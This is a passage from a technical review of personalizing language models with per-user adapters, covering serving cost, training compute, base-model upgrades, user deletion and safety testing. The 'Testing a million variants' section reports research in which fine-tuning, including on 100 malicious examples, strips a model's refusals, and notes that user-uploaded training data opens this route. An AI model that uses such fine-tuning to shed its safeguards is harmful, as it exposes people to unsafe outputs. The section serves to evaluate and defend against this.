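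Serving programs generally accept only LoRA adapters. *Scute* (2026) adds support for five other kinds, and a mixture of four or five kinds took 5% to 17% more time per token than LoRA alone. The restriction to LoRA affects designs like LatentPersonal, which puts a user's vector between the two matrices of a shared adapter. To run it on a standard program, a developer would have to multiply the vector into one of the matrices, and each active user would again need a full adapter in GPU memory. LINEUP's 151 MB bank can stay on the GPU, so nothing has to be loaded, but each request needs its own mixture of four factors. Sui and colleagues calculate storage but do not measure serving speed.

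### Paying in the prompt instead

P-DPO's vectors and FSPO's labeled pairs enter the model as input, so every user's request passes through the same matrices in an ordinary batch. The model has to process this extra input with each request, which is tiny for ten vectors but large for FSPO's pairs. With a million users sending ten requests a day, FSPO's model would process 30 billion extra tokens daily.

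Suppose a GPU reads 10,000 prompt tokens a second. Reading FSPO's pairs then takes 0.3 seconds per request, so after about 70 requests it has used more GPU time than the 20 or so seconds that Tan and colleagues needed to train a private adapter. Serving a user who asks one question a month therefore takes less GPU time with the pairs in the prompt, while serving a heavy user takes less with an adapter. This rough estimate leaves out the slower batches that adapters cause.

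Prompt caching changes this calculation for some users. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses while generating a response. A provider can save these results and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. The profile therefore has to come before the question and stay the same between requests. A system that looks up different past records for each query loses most of the benefit.

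The saved results take up about half a megabyte per token in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and stores 8,192 numbers per token in each. FSPO's 3,000 tokens take up 1.6 GB, nearly 190 times the size of a private adapter, and even POPI's 200-token summary takes up 105 MB. Newer models store less (Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much), but keeping the cache for every user between visits would still be too expensive for a provider. Caching therefore mostly helps within a conversation, and the model has to process a returning user's profile again at least once per visit.

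Private adapters also prevent users from sharing cached prompts. Many services begin every conversation with the same long instructions, and everyone who uses the same model can share one saved copy of the results of processing them. Private adapters make those results different for each user, so the GPU has to process the instructions separately for each of them. P-DPO's vectors cause the same problem because they come before everything else. A text profile avoids it if it comes after the shared instructions.

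Augenstein and colleagues also argue that long prompts on phones take up space better saved for information relevant to the current request, such as the details of an invitation the user is answering.

### Fitting a million users

If each of Tan and colleagues' training runs occupies one GPU for 19 to 23 seconds, fitting a million private adapters takes 5,300 to 6,400 GPU-hours. Generating them instead, at 0.57 seconds each, takes about 160 GPU-hours. FSPO needs no training run per user, and LINEUP trains eight numbers per user in ten steps.

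The compute needed to train a private adapter depends heavily on how much data it learns from. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume four GPU-hours for an adapter trained on a moderately large dataset for a business task. At that rate, a million adapters would take four million GPU-hours. Personal histories are usually much shorter, which makes private adapters practical.

DITTO falls in between, because the language model has to generate hundreds of answers for each user and then train on them. If this takes ten GPU-minutes per user, a million users would need about 167,000 GPU-hours, roughly 30 times as much as supervised training. When a user's tastes change, the model has to be fitted again, which takes the same amount of compute.

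Sharing a base model also saves memory during training. *MinT* keeps one copy loaded and swaps in each user's adapter and training state in turn. Running several such jobs at once on a 4-billion-weight model cut the total time by a factor of 1.77 without increasing peak memory.

Moving the work to users' phones would remove the GPU bill, but memory is tight. Augenstein and colleagues note that high-end phones have 12 to 16 GB for everything they run, and one on-device model's weights alone occupy 3.2 GB after heavy compression. Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for a 4-billion-weight model on a phone with 16 GB of memory by running the frozen weights on its AI chip and the adapter on its main processor. The whole procedure took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

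### When the base model changes

Private adapters and P-DPO's vectors work only with the model they were trained on, and base models change often. Apple changed the language model on its phones at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and according to its documentation, each adapter is specific to a particular version of the model. When the Qwen family moved from version 3 to version 3.5, the smaller of the two models that Chen and colleagues studied went from 28 layers to 24, most of its attention layers changed type, and its vocabulary grew by 63%, so an adapter trained on the old model can't be loaded into the new one.

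A base model update that keeps the same structure is less drastic but still harms personal adapters. Chen and colleagues copied adapters from one release of Qwen3 4B to a later one with retrained weights. The adapters loaded without an error, but their accuracy in predicting how each user would tag films fell by 7.2 points. It fell for 18 of 19 users, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong.

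Retraining from the user's labeled history solves the problem but requires the system to keep that history indefinitely. Heirloom instead uses the old personal model as a teacher. The phone keeps the film descriptions but not the tags the user chose. When a new base model arrives, the old model assigns a probability to each of the 15 possible tags for up to 128 descriptions. Together, these probabilities take up less than 4 KB. The phone then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a fresh adapter to reproduce them.

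The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the old personal model. The figures in brackets are the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3 4B to Qwen3.5 4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model with a general tagging adapter | −15.4 (47%) | −12.1 (38%) | −13.7 (38%) |
| Retraining on the user's labels | +2.4 (21%) | +2.3 (15%) | +0.1 (17%) |
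| Heirloom, with the user's film descriptions | +1.9 (14%) | +0.6 (15%) | −0.3 (13%) |
| Heirloom, with public film descriptions | −0.5 (14%) | −0.9 (13%) | −1.9 (13%) |

Heirloom nearly matches retraining without using any labels. When Chen and colleagues used the old model without its personal adapter as the teacher, accuracy fell 11 to 15 points below the starting level, so the personal information comes from the adapter. Even with descriptions of films the user had never tagged, accuracy fell by less than two points.

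The method copies the old model's mistakes along with its successes, which is partly why it changes fewer answers than retraining does. For headlines, which are free text, retraining on the user's own headlines still worked better. Every test covers only one upgrade. After three or four, each adapter would be copied from an earlier copy, and small errors might add up.

For a policy trained with DPO, the old implicit reward could serve as the teacher. The system would use the old policy and its reference model to rank pairs of new answers, then train the new policy on those rankings. The accuracy of this approach would depend on how well implicit rewards generalize to unfamiliar text, which is a known weakness. Heirloom doesn't test this variant.

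Other methods reuse the weights themselves. When an update keeps the model's structure, ReLoRA builds a starting point from α times the change in the base model plus β times the old adapter, searches for the best α and β, and then fine-tunes. On a news classification task, adding the two unscaled (α = β = 1) gave 35.6% accuracy, while α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 gave 77.2%. ReLoRA reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with, but it needs training and validation data for each adapter, so a personal service would again have to keep every user's labels.

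*Cross-LoRA* (2025) moves adapters between different models without data or training by aligning the main directions in the two models' weight matrices. That would suit personal adapters best of all, but results with a related method are discouraging. Chen and colleagues implemented LoRASuite, which also maps old adapter weights onto the new model, for the Phi upgrade. Accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter.

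When the base model is replaced, methods that share most of their parts across users need one large retraining instead of a million small ones. For LINEUP, the developer trains a new factor bank and recomputes each user's eight numbers from that user's history. P-DPO must retrain its vectors on everyone's preference pairs. FSPO retrains one model, and the users' labeled pairs remain valid because they are text. POPI's summaries can sometimes move to a new model without any training, as its tests on eight other models showed.

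### Deleting a user

A private adapter is a single file that the developer can erase, but fully deleting a user's information also means erasing the adapter's successors and any saved copies. Deleting only the data behind the adapter is not enough. In Heirloom's tests, the old personal model largely reproduced the user's own tags when given descriptions from its training data. An app that deletes her choices but keeps the adapter therefore still holds much of the information, and Heirloom deliberately passes it on to the next adapter. A system like *MinT* keeps many copies, because it stores training checkpoints and past versions so that developers can roll back.

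A user's influence is harder to remove from a shared model. If a P-DPO user leaves, the developer can erase her ten vectors, but her choices also helped train the adapter that everyone uses, and the only certain way to remove their influence is to retrain without them. Removal is easier with LINEUP and FSPO, provided that the people they serve are not the people whose data trained the shared parts. Erasing a LINEUP user's code and history, or an FSPO user's labeled pairs, then leaves nothing of hers in the model. This stops being true if the developer later adds real users' choices to the training set, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

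### Testing a million variants

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used LoRA to train 150 checkpoints of two small models on two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They then sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. The share fulfilled rose substantially for both models with both datasets.

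The share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled also varied across five runs that differed only in their random seeds. In the worst case, one version fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Testing one adapter therefore gives a developer only a rough idea of how the next one will behave, even if both were trained the same way.

Safety declined much less when Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the questions. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content and not from fine-tuning as such, which is a concern for personal adapters because they are meant to teach the model to write unlike itself. But each training run used more than 14,000 examples, far more than DITTO's seven texts, and nobody has shown how the damage scales down to that size. Deliberate misuse needs much less data. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 malicious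 examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards, and a service that trains an adapter on whatever a user uploads would give a malicious user the chance to do the same.

Testing every adapter takes a lot of computation. Sending 440 requests to each of a million adapters means generating 440 million answers, as many as the users would request in 44 days at ten a day each, and the developer would need to repeat the test after every refit. Testing a sample takes less computation but can miss unsafe adapters. If 3,000 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all adapters would fail, which still allows for nearly a thousand unsafe adapters among a million.

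Limiting what an adapter can change is more promising. During fine-tuning, *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal features a model uses to refuse requests and lets the rest change. Ordinary LoRA models became substantially less safe after training on school arithmetic. Models trained with this protection kept much more of their safety and did comparably well at arithmetic.

Small personal settings limit the damage by design. LINEUP's theory bounds how far ten training steps can move a user's code from its first guess. The bound is between 0.03 and 0.23 with the learning rates that Sui and colleagues used, whatever the user's data contain. A developer could therefore test codes spread across the allowed range and learn something about every user at once. The mixture of shared factors also varies by user and query, so it would need testing too, but it always draws on the same 32 factors.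 There is no such guarantee for 4.19 million free weights.

Personalizing through text also has risks. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared dialogue agents that remember facts about a user with the same models without memory. In most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often against the agents with memory, even though the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in agents that stored detailed records of past events and least in one that stored more abstract notes. By analogy, POPI's short summaries might be safer than FSPO's raw pairs, though the paper tested neither. With text, however, the developer has only one set of weights to repair.

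### What companies deploy

Adapters are already in commercial use, but mostly for products and organizations. The company in Jaiswal and colleagues' study runs hundreds of them behind services for millions of customers, and some of these adapters fit a model to a customer's own data. OpenAI sells fine-tuning to developers, who use it to adapt models for their applications. On phones, Apple and Google let app developers attach adapters to the built-in language model. In all these cases, many people share each adapter, so the owner can justify testing it properly, and much of the traffic goes to a few popular adapters.

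An adapter for each consumer would lose both advantages. Chen and colleagues cite recent work that trains personal adapters on phones, which avoids the serving problem because each phone has only one user. The provider also doesn't get the weights, so it can't check them for lost safeguards.
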